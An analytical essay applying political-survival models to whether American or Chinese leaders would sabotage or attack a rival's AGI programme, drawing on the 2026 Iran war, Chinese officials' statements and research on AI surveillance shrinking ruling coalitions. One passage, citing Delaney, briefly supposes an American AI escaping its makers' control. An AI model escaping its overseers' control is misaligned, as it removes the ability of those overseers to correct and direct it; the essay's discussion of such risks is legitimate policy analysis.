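The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. According to CNAS, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. On 25 September, after another summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing called it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in a statement the next day. The next exchange is due by November, so as of early October there are no results to judge.

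An incident channel could make war less likely after an ambiguous event. AI projects sometimes fail for ordinary technical reasons, and a government that suspects sabotage could ask its rival before retaliating. A denial would be weak evidence, since a rival that had carried out the sabotage would have every reason to deny it. Talks also give a leader a response to show critics who demand action, as the blockade of Cuba did for Kennedy.

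An agreement to limit AGI itself would be much harder to reach. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, explain that military and civilian AI are so alike and so widely used that inspectors could not check one without learning secrets about the other. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as distinct hardware, that make military AI systems easier to recognise. These would help each side judge what the other was building, but a worried leader could not use them to tell how close a commercial laboratory was to AGI.

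## What the models imply for an American president facing a Chinese AGI

If American intelligence agencies tell a president that a Chinese laboratory will probably have AGI within a year, the president can wait, order covert sabotage or attack openly. Selectorate theory predicts that the president will be cautious. The evidence on leaders' tenure gives less reason to expect caution, and both predictions change if the president cannot run again.

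### A large coalition and a nuclear-armed opponent

An American president, like a prime minister in a two-party system, can in principle win with roughly a quarter of the voters. In the earlier example, war became attractive to a leader with a large coalition only when the chance of victory was above 70 per cent.

An open attack on China would probably fall short of that. If a strike had an 80 per cent chance of stopping the programme and an independent 50 per cent chance of starting a war, it would have only a 40 per cent chance of stopping the programme without a war. Covert action looks better under the theory because supporters can punish only failures they know about.

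Under selectorate theory, a president who expects to lose office after a defeat has reason to commit more forces when a war goes badly. This makes an open attack on China even more dangerous, because a limited strike could become a much larger war with a nuclear-armed country.

### Tenure and retirement

Debs and Goemans found no clear effect of victory or defeat on how long democratic leaders stay in office, which suggests that fear of defeat restrains a president less than selectorate theory claims. A president is also harder to remove than a prime minister, who can lose a confidence vote the week after a military disaster. The president's term is fixed, the Senate has never removed a president by conviction, and voters judge the president on a single date known in advance.

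A president who attacks soon after an election has years to recover politically. The political scientist Kurt Gaubatz found in 1991 that democracies tend to get involved in military disputes early in the electoral cycle.

Presidents can also expect a fairly safe retirement. In July 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, which probably covers an order to use force. In Debs and Goemans's model, if a president's retirement is safe and their hold on office does not depend on the war, they would decide much as a unified state does. The commitment problem then applies in full, because even a president who is secure in office has reason to fear what China could do with AGI.

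### Presidents who cannot run again

The Twenty-second Amendment bars anyone from winning the presidency more than twice, so Donald Trump cannot run in 2028. Zeigler, Pierskalla and Mazumder (2013), in *War and the Reelection Motive*, point out that selectorate theory makes no precise prediction for such a leader. Term limits leave the winning coalition the same size but make it irrelevant, because supporters can no longer keep the leader in office.

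The loyalty norm also weakens in a president's final term, because it rests on future rewards and everyone knows the president will have none to give after leaving office. Ambitious party members start looking to the successor for those rewards.

Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2017), in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace*, model what happens when the prospect of re-election no longer restrains a leader. Two countries can attack each other or stay at peace. An attack brings spoils now but leads to lasting conflict. Leaders feel only a fraction of the losses that war imposes on their citizens.

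In an invented example, each country has wealth of 1, attacking a peaceful country brings spoils of 0.3, and fighting costs 0.2 per term, of which the leader bears a quarter, or 0.05. An attack therefore gains the leader 0.25 in the current term. It also leads to war in every later term, which costs the leader a total of 0.2 if each term counts for 0.8 of the one before. That is less than the gain, so a leader in a final term attacks. If the leader could win another term worth 0.1, and voters would refuse it to anyone who broke the peace, attacking would cost a further 0.08. The total cost would then be 0.28, more than the gain, so the leader would keep the peace. Citizens bear the whole cost of fighting, so they would lose 0.8 later for a gain of 0.1 now and would never want the attack.

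Some evidence supports this argument. Zeigler and colleagues studied 48 democracies with term limits from 1976 to 2000 and found that reaching a final term made a leader over 50 per cent more likely to initiate conflict. *Democratic Peace and Electoral Accountability* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2014), which uses data on 177 countries from 1816 to 2001, reports that pairs of democracies fought less than other pairs only if both leaders could run again. In countries that allowed two terms, conflict was more likely in the second.

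These findings do not transfer easily to a dispute over Chinese AGI. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, a 50 per cent increase would raise it only to 3 per cent. Militarised disputes include threats and minor clashes, so the result does not show that final-term leaders start more major wars. The comparison between pairs of democracies is weak evidence about a dispute with China, and the model has no rising rival, so it leaves out the preventive motive. Leaders who reach a second term may also differ from those who don't, for example in experience.

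Zeigler and colleagues found, by contrast, that recessions made leaders more likely to start conflicts, but only if they could still run again. They also cite Gregory Hess and Athanasios Orphanides, who estimated that between 1953 and 1988 the chance of the United States going to war was about 60 per cent in years when a president who could run again faced a recession, and about 30 per cent otherwise. A first-term president might therefore welcome a foreign confrontation during a recession to distract voters, although a confrontation with China would be very damaging.

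A term limit may also weaken a president's threats. Conconi and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which Kyle Haynes found that presidents barred from re-election do worse in crisis bargaining. If Chinese leaders expect a threat to lapse when the president leaves office, they may continue their AGI programme and wait for the next president.

### Party, donors and successor

A final-term president still needs some support. If the House impeaches, the president stays in office as long as 34 of the 100 senators vote to acquit. In selectorate terms, a president who depended on tens of millions of voters in the first term depends on a few dozen politicians in the second. Senators are easier to reward individually than voters, with appointments, endorsements or money for their states. But they have their own elections to win, so their loyalty depends partly on the president's popularity with the party's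 voters.

AI companies and their investors benefit from alarm about China when it brings lighter regulation, but they would lose a great deal from a war in which their data centres were obvious targets. A president who relied on their donations would therefore have reason to talk about the AI race without attacking anyone.

The successor has the most at stake. Suppose that a strike is worth 0.1 to the president as policy, after allowing for the danger of war, but would cut the party's chance of winning the next presidential election by 30 percentage points. A president who is running and values victory at 1 would lose 0.3 in expectation, and so refuses to strike. If a successor is running instead, and the president values the successor's victory at only 0.25, the expected loss is 0.075, and the president orders the strike.

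The successor would weigh the same strike differently. A failed attack in 2027 would hurt the party's candidate in 2028, while a Chinese breakthrough in 2030 would come in the middle of that candidate's first term. A confident vice-president might want the departing president to act and take the blame, but a cautious one would want no war before the election.

Some scholars doubt that term limits matter much, a view Zeigler and colleagues call permanent referendum theory. It holds that presidents depend on public approval throughout their time in office because an unpopular president cannot get much done. A final-term president would therefore have almost as much reason as a first-term one to avoid an unpopular war.

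### Who would accuse a president of losing the AI race

Politicians in both parties already describe AI as a contest with China that the United States could lose. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects many of their statements. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan makes dominance in a global race its main goal. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has said that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere".

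Critics could quote these statements against the president after a Chinese breakthrough. A president whose own plan set dominance as the goal could hardly say later that second place was acceptable, much as Kennedy's public warnings made it hard for him to tolerate missiles in Cuba. The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and their committees could hold hearings on who let China get ahead.

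So far, though, most people who invoke the race with China have done so to argue for domestic policies. Senator Ted Cruz used it in 2025 to argue against European-style regulation, and lobbyists used it to support a ban on state AI laws. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, used it to justify putting AI into military systems quickly, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A president can meet these demands by cutting rules or spending money, without attacking a Chinese data centre. Under the blame rule, such measures reduce the penalty for waiting at little risk.

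Arbel and Tokson think the idea of a race is mistaken because there is no finish line and knowledge spreads quickly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model four months after OpenAI's first one. If leads are that short, being second would do less damage than critics claim, and a strike that delayed China by a few months would achieve little. But critics may blame a president for losing a race that experts consider meaningless, as Kennedy blamed the Republicans for a missile gap that did not exist.

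Voters seem to have other priorities. The three they named most often in a late-October 2026 poll of six swing states were the cost of living, jobs and ending the war with Iran, according to Truthdig's *The Straight of Hormuz Midterms*. AI could matter to them through jobs, but a Chinese laboratory's announcement would not immediately raise fuel prices, whereas a war with China would disrupt trade at once. Most of the pressure to act would come from legislators, officials and commentators, as in Saunders's account of elites, but voters would punish the president for a costly war.

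The timing of a Chinese breakthrough also affects the political case for an attack. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, argued that policymakers could have to deal with events connected with AGI this decade, if not during the present presidential term. If the chance of a breakthrough is 20 per cent before January 2029 and 60 per cent in the next term, then with the earlier values for blame, an attack would need an 87 per cent chance of success to help a leader politically in the present term and 69 per cent in the next. The winner of the 2028 election, who can normally run again, would therefore have more reason than Trump to fear blame for waiting.

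### What the war with Iran shows

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best recent test of these predictions. Trump presented it as a way to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, so it was preventive in the same sense that an attack on an AGI programme would be.

Selectorate theory predicts that a president who starts a war will choose a weak opponent and expect to win, and Trump did both with Iran. *The Warnings That Came Before a War Now Reaching the Six-Month Mark*, a Wall Street Journal account in Hindustan Times, reports that senior aides and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told him Iran was at its weakest in decades. He promised the war would be over within six weeks. His intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, warned him that Iran would rush to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil and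 gas trade passes. Mint's *Trump knew the risk of Iran blocking the Strait of Hormuz* reports that he thought Iran would probably give in before closing it.

His confidence came partly from two earlier successes, the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Two successes are weak evidence, because two operations that each have a 50% chance of working will both work a quarter of the time. Target selection protects a country from bad wars only if its leader judges the odds well. A president who had seen covert sabotage of Chinese projects work twice could likewise become overconfident about an open attack.

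Iran closed the strait, and the war outlasted an April ceasefire and a June interim agreement. By late August, 18 American service members had died. *US voters fire back* (2026), an opinion article in Gulf News, reports that diesel reached a record of almost $6.40 a gallon in mid-September and that the Pentagon estimated the war's cost at over $47 billion. An October poll put Trump's approval at 31 per cent, the lowest of either of his terms (Outlook India, *Trump Approval Rating Falls to 31% Ahead of US Midterm Elections 2026*, 2026).

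On 3 November the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. Democrats will have more than 250 of the 435 House seats and at least 55 in the Senate (Bennett 2026, *Trump says no Iran deal needed after conflict drove GOP's midterm losses*). In exit polls, 74 per cent of voters called the war a crucial or major factor in their vote, and 62 per cent said using force had been the wrong decision.

The midterm defeat had other causes besides the war. The president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since 1945, and CBS News (2026) found in its exit polls that voters who thought the economy was bad favoured the Democrats. The war also raised fuel prices, so no poll can cleanly separate its effect from that of the economy. But Vance wrote the morning after the election that "the reason we lost is the war", and Trump agreed.

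Trump himself stayed in office. If nothing else intervenes, a dataset such as Archigos will record a president who governed through an unpopular war and left in January 2029 because of a term limit. That would count as evidence that wars do not affect how long democratic leaders last, even though voters had punished his party severely. Debs and Goemans's finding may therefore be accurate about leaders' tenure but understate how much a war hurts a leader who cares about the party.

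Voters do not seem to have spared Republicans who opposed the war. Of the five House Republicans who voted in September to restrict it and ran again, four lost, according to Arutz Sheva's *הסנאט דחה ניסיון להגביל את סמכות טראמפ לתקוף באיראן*. At least two were already in tight races and might have lost anyway, but the result fits Croco's view that blame depends on political connections. Vance would be culpable by her definition if he became president during the war, even though he was its strongest opponent in Trump's inner circle (The Indian Express' *Inside Trump’s road to war*).

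The war fits poorly with selectorate theory's claim about effort. The theory predicts that a leader with a large coalition will commit more resources as victory slips away, but $47 billion is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's American national income. In late July Trump ordered a very large assault and then called it off, and in August he turned to sanctions and a blockade. Fear of casualties and higher oil prices may explain this better than the theory, and a president who no longer needed votes had less to gain personally from victory.

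The June agreement with Iran is evidence on whether voters punish concessions. Trump explained the deal to confidants by citing internal polling in which nearly 80 per cent of Americans wanted an agreement, whatever it contained. Prominent Republicans attacked it for leaving Iran's nuclear programme largely intact (The Week, *‘America First’ tested*, 2026). The public's attitude supports Debs and Goemans, who think democratic leaders can make concessions fairly safely, while the Republican reaction supports Saunders. A president who struck a deal with Beijing on AGI could expect a similar split, though voters tired of an expensive war are readier to accept a compromise than voters at peace.

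After the elections Trump said he would make the same decision again. On 12 November he announced that he no longer wanted a deal and took Vance off the negotiations. A president who gave little weight to his successor's prospects would behave this way, although any president has reason to defend a decision that cannot be undone. Soha's *Tổng thống Mỹ Trump cảnh báo đảng Dân chủ* reported on 26 November that Trump said in an interview that the war had funding until at least the end of January and that the Democrats would turn a victory into a defeat if they ended it. If they do end it, he can blame them for the outcome.

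The Iran war probably makes an attack on China less attractive to a president who can run again, because it shows the damage a failed preventive war can do. With a 50 per cent chance of a breakthrough during the term, raising the blame rule's penalty for failure from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the chance of success an attack needs from 73 to 80 per cent. The comparison with Iran also understates the danger of attacking China, which trades far more with the United States than Iran did and can strike American cities with nuclear weapons.

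### Where the predictions differ

The theories all imply that a first-term president should be wary of openly attacking China, though for different reasons. Their implications for a final-term president differ.

| Theory | President who can run again | President in a final term |
|---|---|---|
| Selectorate theory | Avoids poor odds and prefers deniable action | Has less to fear from voters; depends on party and successor |
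| Debs and Goemans's model | Weighs the stakes against the costs, with little fear for office | Does the same |
| Model by Conconi and colleagues | Holds back for fear of losing re-election | Loses that restraint |
| Permanent referendum theory | Follows public approval | Does the same |

Trump's last two years will be a small test. He can't run again, and the midterms are over. If elections had been restraining him, he should be more willing to use force in 2027 and 2028 than he was before. If presidents depend on approval throughout their terms, his ratings in the low thirties should push him towards a settlement. Debs and Goemans's model predicts no particular change. One president can't settle the matter, and a Democratic Congress that refuses to pay for the war could restrain him whatever his own incentives are.

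The 2028 campaign may provide more evidence about China. If candidates promise to prevent a Chinese AGI by any means, they must think voters or party elites will reward toughness despite Iran. If they compete to promise no new wars, the expected penalty for a failed attack has risen. Neither kind of promise would show what a president does in secret. Selectorate theory's most distinctive prediction for the American case is covert sabotage, and if the sabotage works as intended, researchers may not learn of it until the government declassifies documents decades later.

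## What the models imply for China's leaders facing an American AGI

China's leader would have the same options against an American AGI programme as an American president would have against a Chinese one, but he answers to far fewer people and has no election date to plan around. He may also believe that an American breakthrough would threaten the Communist Party's rule.

### Who can remove the leader

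Under the Party's rules, the Central Committee elects the general secretary. It had 205 full members when a Party congress chose it in October 2022, so a majority is 103. In practice, a smaller group makes the choice beforehand. Most of that group comes from the Politburo, which started with 24 members, and its seven-man Standing Committee. The Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands the army and the armed police. Control of troops can decide a succession even in a civilian regime. In October 1976, a month after Mao's death, Hua Guofeng used the unit that guards the leadership to arrest Mao's widow and three of her allies.

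Published measures of coalition size give little help because they differ so widely on China. China must score near the bottom of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's index, because it has no independent opposition or electoral body and a single party controls the succession. Bormann and Hug's method counts the ethnic groups represented in government, so it would put the coalition at around nine tenths of the population, the Han Chinese share.

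The next table applies the retention condition to three readings of China's system. As before, the state has 100 units of resources, the war uses 20 of them, and supporters expect a challenger to be as good as the leader.

| Who decides (invented payoffs) | W | S | Leader's advantage | After a defeat worth −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo majority, with the whole Party eligible to replace them | 13 | 100 million | 6.15 | 5.65 |
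| Central Committee majority, with the whole Party eligible | 103 | 100 million | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Central Committee majority, with only its own members eligible | 103 | 205 | 0.29 | −0.21 |

The leader survives defeat in the first two readings but loses office in the third. The Party has just over 100 million members, but few could realistically hope to join the inner circle, so the true selectorate, S, is probably much closer to the third row's value than the official membership figure suggests.

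Xi depends on the coalition, but he has also changed it. The national legislature abolished the presidency's two-term limit in 2018, and he took a third term as Party leader in 2022 without naming a successor. By the end of January 2026, purges had left only Xi and one general of the Central Military Commission's original seven members. He may have been able to dismiss his top commanders because he does not need them, which would imply a smaller coalition. Or he may have dismissed them because he feared them, which would imply that he is less secure.

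Xi's coalition may also be gaining new members. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, notes that one of Xi's closest allies heads the commission overseeing science and technology, and that the state promotes AI firms that follow Xi's priorities. He suggests that these firms' leaders could become an alternative base of support, but says nobody yet knows how far this goes.

### How past leaders left office

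| Leader | How he left | What happened in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Mao Zedong | Died in office, 1976 | – |
| Hua Guofeng | Deng and his allies pushed him out by stages, 1980–81 | Kept a seat on the Central Committee |
| Hu Yaobang | Resigned under pressure, January 1987 | Kept his Politburo seat |
| Zhao Ziyang | Party elders removed him, June 1989 | House arrest, which lasted until he died in 2005 |
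| Deng Xiaoping | Gave up his last major Party post, November 1989 | Remained the most influential figure in the Party |
| Jiang Zemin | Retired as general secretary, 2002 | Kept command of the military until 2004 |
| Hu Jintao | Retired, 2012 | Lived quietly in Beijing |

Of the six who left office alive, only Zhao was punished within a year, by house arrest, which Goemans counts as prison. That is one in six, compared with 41 per cent for nondemocratic leaders generally. But six cases are very few, and some people who came close to the top fared far worse. Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, died in custody in 1969. Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country.

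Xi's retirement could be more dangerous for him than Jiang's or Hu Jintao's was for them. He has imprisoned rivals and their allies, and whoever replaced him would have reason to fear his return. In Debs and Goemans's terms, this lowers the value of being out of office.

No leader in the table lost power because of a war, so China's record provides no direct evidence about defeat. In the 1980s the elders forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang because they thought he had been too soft on student protests, and Zhao Ziyang because he opposed martial law in 1989. Both seemed weak towards a threat to the Party's rule, and a leader who let America reach AGI first might face the same accusation.

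The closest parallel for a foreign policy failure comes from the Soviet Union. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, two years after he withdrew the missiles from Cuba. They held the crisis against him, along with many domestic failures, but let him retire on a pension.

### Why the predictions conflict

Selectorate theory predicts that a leader with a small coalition is likely to survive a failed or costly policy. China's zero-Covid controls fit this prediction well. Xi dropped them abruptly in December 2022 after street protests, and no top leader lost his post over the policy. Li Qiang, who ran Shanghai during its two-month lockdown, became premier the following March. By this reasoning, Xi could order sabotage of American laboratories and survive its exposure. The theory also predicts that he would commit few resources to a war.

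The evidence on tenure suggests China's leader has more to fear from defeat. Debs and Goemans estimate that defeat multiplies a nondemocratic leader's risk of losing office by about 2.3, which would raise a 3 per cent yearly risk to about 7 per cent. That is still low, but a ruler who expects prison or worse after losing power would care a lot about the extra four points. If he is very secure in peacetime, the same fear gives him a reason to avoid war.

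Debs and Goemans also found that civilian dictators were less likely than military ones to get into wars, as their model predicted. Xi is a civilian by career, although he chairs the Central Military Commission. China's history fits this finding. The country fought wars under Mao and Deng, who had both spent years at war before they governed, but has fought none under Jiang, Hu Jintao or Xi, who had never commanded troops in one. Trade with the West and a stronger nuclear force could equally explain the change.

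The predictions conflict partly because they concern different dangers to a leader. Selectorate theory is about whether supporters would gain by changing leaders, while the tenure data also count removal by a victorious enemy. Croco and Weeks's results suggest that the average of 2.3 may be too high for a ruler whose colleagues cannot organise against him. The disagreement about China therefore depends on whether the Politburo could still vote Xi out, which outsiders cannot observe unless it tries.

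### If the Party's rule is at stake

In a speech to officials in December 2012, a month after he took office, Xi asked why the Soviet Communist Party had collapsed. According to leaked accounts, he complained that nobody had been man enough to resist. A leader who thinks this way may judge American AGI by whether it could bring down his own party, as the end of the Cold War brought down the Soviet one.

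Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy describes how an American AGI might threaten China's leaders. Once a laboratory automated AI research, a small American lead could grow quickly and give Washington a decisive economic and then military advantage. China would then be vulnerable to American intervention, and the United States has sometimes tried to overthrow governments that challenged its core interests. An American AI that escaped its makers' control would be no better for Beijing.

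The threat of removal by a foreign power changes each model's prediction. In selectorate theory, coalition members who would lose everything if the regime fell would want the leader to act, and to spend heavily if war came, as China did in Korea. In Debs and Goemans's model, waiting would risk the worst possible fate for the leader. Chiozza and Goemans's finding about leaders who expect forcible removal would also apply, although their evidence mostly concerns coups and revolts.

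The next table uses the earlier rule for disrupting a rival's programme, with the same chances of success, detection and war. L is again the extra risk of removal that a leader faces by waiting. The "tolerant coalition" columns follow selectorate theory and add a 5 per cent risk of removal after an exposed failure and a 10 per cent risk in a war. The "vulnerable leader" columns follow the tenure findings and raise these risks to 30 and 60 per cent.

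| Option (invented numbers) | Tolerant coalition, L = 5% | Vulnerable leader, L = 5% | Tolerant coalition, L = 50% | Vulnerable leader, L = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Covert sabotage | 4% | 6% | 35% | 37% |
| Open cyberattack | 6% | 22% | 26% | 42% |
| Physical strike | 6% | 34% | 11% | 38% |

When L is low, a leader with a tolerant coalition can do almost anything, whereas a vulnerable leader does best by waiting. When L is high, waiting is the worst option for both. But the very low risk from a strike depends on supporters being able to keep their leader in office after a war with the United States. If war carried a 60 per cent risk of losing office whatever his supporters wanted, a strike would leave him with a risk of about 36 per cent, and an open cyberattack would be the best choice at 31 per cent.

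An attack is also less useful to a leader who expects to stay in office for a long time, because an attack succeeds in the table if it delays the rival until the leader has left office. Xi can hope to govern for another decade. If this halved the chance of success for every option, the vulnerable leader's risk after a strike would rise to 54 per cent, which is worse than waiting. Sabotage, at 45 per cent, would still be slightly better than waiting.

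China probably has the capacity for secret action. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of critical infrastructure, in some cases staying for at least five years. China denies this. Breaking into a network is easier than destroying what depends on it, so the reported access is little evidence of how much damage the hackers could do.

The leader would have to be quite pessimistic to put L at 50 per cent. L is the chance that the United States achieves AGI while he is in power, that AGI gives it a decisive advantage, and that Washington then uses the advantage to end Party rule. If he puts the chances of these three steps at 90, 80 and 70 per cent, L is about 50 per cent. If he puts them at 70, 30 and 25 per cent, L is about 5 per cent.

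He can also reduce L without attacking anyone. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads in mid-2024 and would have over 1,000 by 2030. If Fearon is right that AGI would not overcome nuclear deterrence, a larger and better-hidden arsenal would protect the Party with smaller losses than a strike on American data centres. China was expanding its arsenal before AGI became a common worry, so the build-up is not evidence that its leaders fear AGI.

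### What Chinese officials and analysts say about AGI

Most outside experts doubt that AGI drives Chinese policy. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and public services rather than pursue AGI. The government's August 2025 "AI Plus" plan sets adoption targets of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

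Part of the dispute is about translation, because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* calls AGI a top-priority project of the Party's technology planners. Critics reply that many of the documents behind this claim make more sense if the term means general-purpose AI. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a newsletter debate between a sceptic and a believer, cites an article in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, that explained the term as AI that can do several tasks after the Politburo had used it. The believer answers that the article was almost two years old, and that a scientist who once briefed Xi has since written of moving beyond "weak" AI. *Comprehensive up to date resources*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes ChinaTalk's verdict that the sceptic has the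 stronger case, especially on government policy.

CNAS takes a middle position, finding that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal of Chinese AI work. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, goes further and says the national government shares the goal of reaching AGI, though China may get there by routes other than large statistical models.

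Several Chinese companies want AGI, and some have a different idea of how to get it. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai, describes a "brain" that acts on the world through hands and feet and learns continually from the results, according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. A shortage of computing power may encourage such ideas. In January 2026 the head of Alibaba's Qwen models said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

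The most direct Chinese discussion of AGI and war is *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025), published in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, in January 2025. Rong and Hu are at the National Defense University, which trains the most senior commanders, and Hu designed the army's first large computer wargaming system. They accept that AGI could reduce miscalculation but argue that it could also make people overconfident. Because AGI would favour the attacker, they write, "the optimal defensive strategy becomes striking first". They end by urging readers to guard against an enemy's surprise attack with AGI.

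This logic of preemption applies to a world where armies already have AGI. Rong and Hu do not propose attacking an American laboratory to prevent such a world. They also warn that a lack of practical experience makes it easy to overestimate an enemy's AGI, a mistake that would raise L. The article had no visible follow-up. Later military writing turned to using existing models, and *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) also treats integration as the key to the army's goals.

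Chinese officials have said more about AI as a danger to Party rule. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, put political security first in an article in the state magazine *China Cyberspace*. He warned that people with hidden motives could use faked video and audio to wage a propaganda war against China, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). He named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as new threats to cybersecurity. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'* adds that he cited the use of AI in the war with Iran to show how fast military technology was changing. He did not mention human extinction, as Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China*.

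Chen's article supports the idea that the security services see American AI as a threat to the regime, though the threat he describes is subversion and hacking. He proposes tighter Party control and stricter supervision at home. Destroying an American data centre would do little to stop faked videos, which existing models can already produce, so a leader who shares Chen's fears has more reason to censor and spy than to attack.

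Xi's public remarks are conciliatory. Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) reports that in his talks with Trump in Washington on 24 September, he said the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other". After the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI, but no written statement included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese account, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. A government planning sabotage would say much the same in public, so these statements are weak evidence of what Xi would do in private.

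### How doubts about AGI affect the incentive to strike

A leader who doubts that larger language models lead to AGI will put L near the table's low columns, where open attack gains him nothing. If he expects the breakthrough to come from machines that learn by acting in the world, America's data centres are also the wrong target. And if Chinese companies can follow within months, as they have so far, the United States may never have a lead large enough to threaten him. But IAPS notes that without enough chips, China might not be able to compete even if it stole the best American models.

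Mistaken doubt can also make a crisis worse. IAPS observes that China could spend years on other designs and then be surprised by American superintelligence. China's leader might move from the low-L columns to the high-L columns within a year, with no agreement in place and little time to strengthen his defences. He would be deciding whether to attack when attack looked most useful and his information was probably poor.

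Delaney puts the chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment from an American superintelligence at about 70 per cent. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will take action that delays American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Together, these figures give a 42 per cent chance of such a delay and about a 25 per cent chance that the United States also backs down. These are one analyst's judgements, and the first depends on Chinese awareness growing as AI improves. If the present scepticism lasted and the first figure were 30 per cent, the chance of such a delay would fall to 18 per cent.

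American statements can also change Chinese estimates of what Washington would do with an advantage. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for slowing China's progress enough to widen the American lead. Mint reports that the Party-run *Global Times* called his plan an "unrealistic delusion". Chinese leaders who think the plan is realistic would have more reason to fear an American AGI, even if they doubted one was close.

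## How AI could change the number of people a leader depends on

The predictions about American and Chinese leaders took the size of the winning coalition, W, as given. But leaders need particular people for the work those people do. Soldiers and police protect the government, officials carry out its decisions, and taxpayers fund it. Any of these groups can cause trouble by stopping. If AI did their work, or watched them closely enough to catch disloyalty early, a leader might be able to stay in power with fewer supporters.

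Researchers have only begun to connect this idea to theories of political survival. Félix, Duarte and colleagues note in *Political survival in autocracies in the AI era* that spending on AI is rising in autocracies, but that no comprehensive theory yet explains how AI affects a ruler's hold on power.

### Soldiers, workers and taxpayers

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), security forces restrain a government partly because they can overthrow it, or stand aside while others do, if it harms them or the communities they come from. They can also refuse orders, as units or individuals. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints.

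Such refusals can matter, as they did in South Korea. When President Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, many soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly, which helped legislators meet and vote the decree down. A president who commanded obedient machines would not have faced this resistance. A democratic leader needs the support of roughly a quarter of voters only as long as the armed forces won't keep a loser in office. If machines would, automation could shrink W without any change to electoral law.

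Von Knebel argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of existing research, that the right to vote may owe something to rulers' need for ordinary people. Rulers found it easier to raise mass armies if they also extended political rights, and most European laws on universal suffrage date from around the time of major wars. Rulers also needed citizens to pay for those wars and, later, educated workers for their industries. If machines fight and work in place of people, governments have less to gain from sharing power. Von Knebel compares the possible result with the Gulf states, where oil lets rulers pay for public services without depending on their citizens' labour.

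However, a right may outlast the reason it was granted. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and Britain did so in the early 1960s, and neither took the vote away from anyone. Von Knebel also acknowledges that there are few historical cases and many confounding factors, that drones are unlikely to replace all military personnel soon, and that cheap autonomous weapons might spread to rebels and give rulers a new reason to fear the public.

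### Watching the elite

The most direct evidence on coalition size comes from *When Algorithms Replace Parties* (Martínez Pérez, 2026), a conference paper on 65 authoritarian regimes between 2000 and 2023. Dictators have traditionally relied on parties and legislatures to learn who is disloyal. Martínez Pérez argues that facial recognition, predictive policing and automated monitoring of social media give them this information directly. Members of the elite know that the ruler may be watching, so they hide their opinions and talk less to one another. This makes it harder for them to bargain as a group, and the ruler can stay in power with the support of fewer of them.

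To test this, he combined an index of AI surveillance with data on political parties. He compared each regime with itself over time and accounted for changes that affected all regimes in the same year. Regimes that adopted AI surveillance had smaller ruling coalitions, more cohesive ruling parties, more personal rule and fewer opposition seats in the legislature.

In April 2026 Martínez Pérez described these results as associations, but by September he was writing that adoption "reduces" coalition size. The method supports the earlier wording better. A ruler who is already purging rivals may buy surveillance systems as part of the same effort, and the technology would then appear to cause a change that was already under way. He also found that ruling parties' local branches grew stronger, which suggests that rulers still needed local party members even as they relied less on senior figures.

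Surveillance may also force a ruler to pay the remaining supporters more. In the basic model, supporters risk losing their place only if they defect to a new ruler. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) extends the model to supporters who are also unsure of their place under the current ruler, for example because of purges. The closer that risk is to the risk of defecting, the more the ruler must pay. If a supporter receives 8 a year and has a one in five chance of dismissal, the place is worth only 6.4 on average, and the ruler would have to pay 10 to bring it back to 8. Supporters who escape a purge can therefore end up better off, which may explain why they allow purges. The effect shrinks as the coalition grows.

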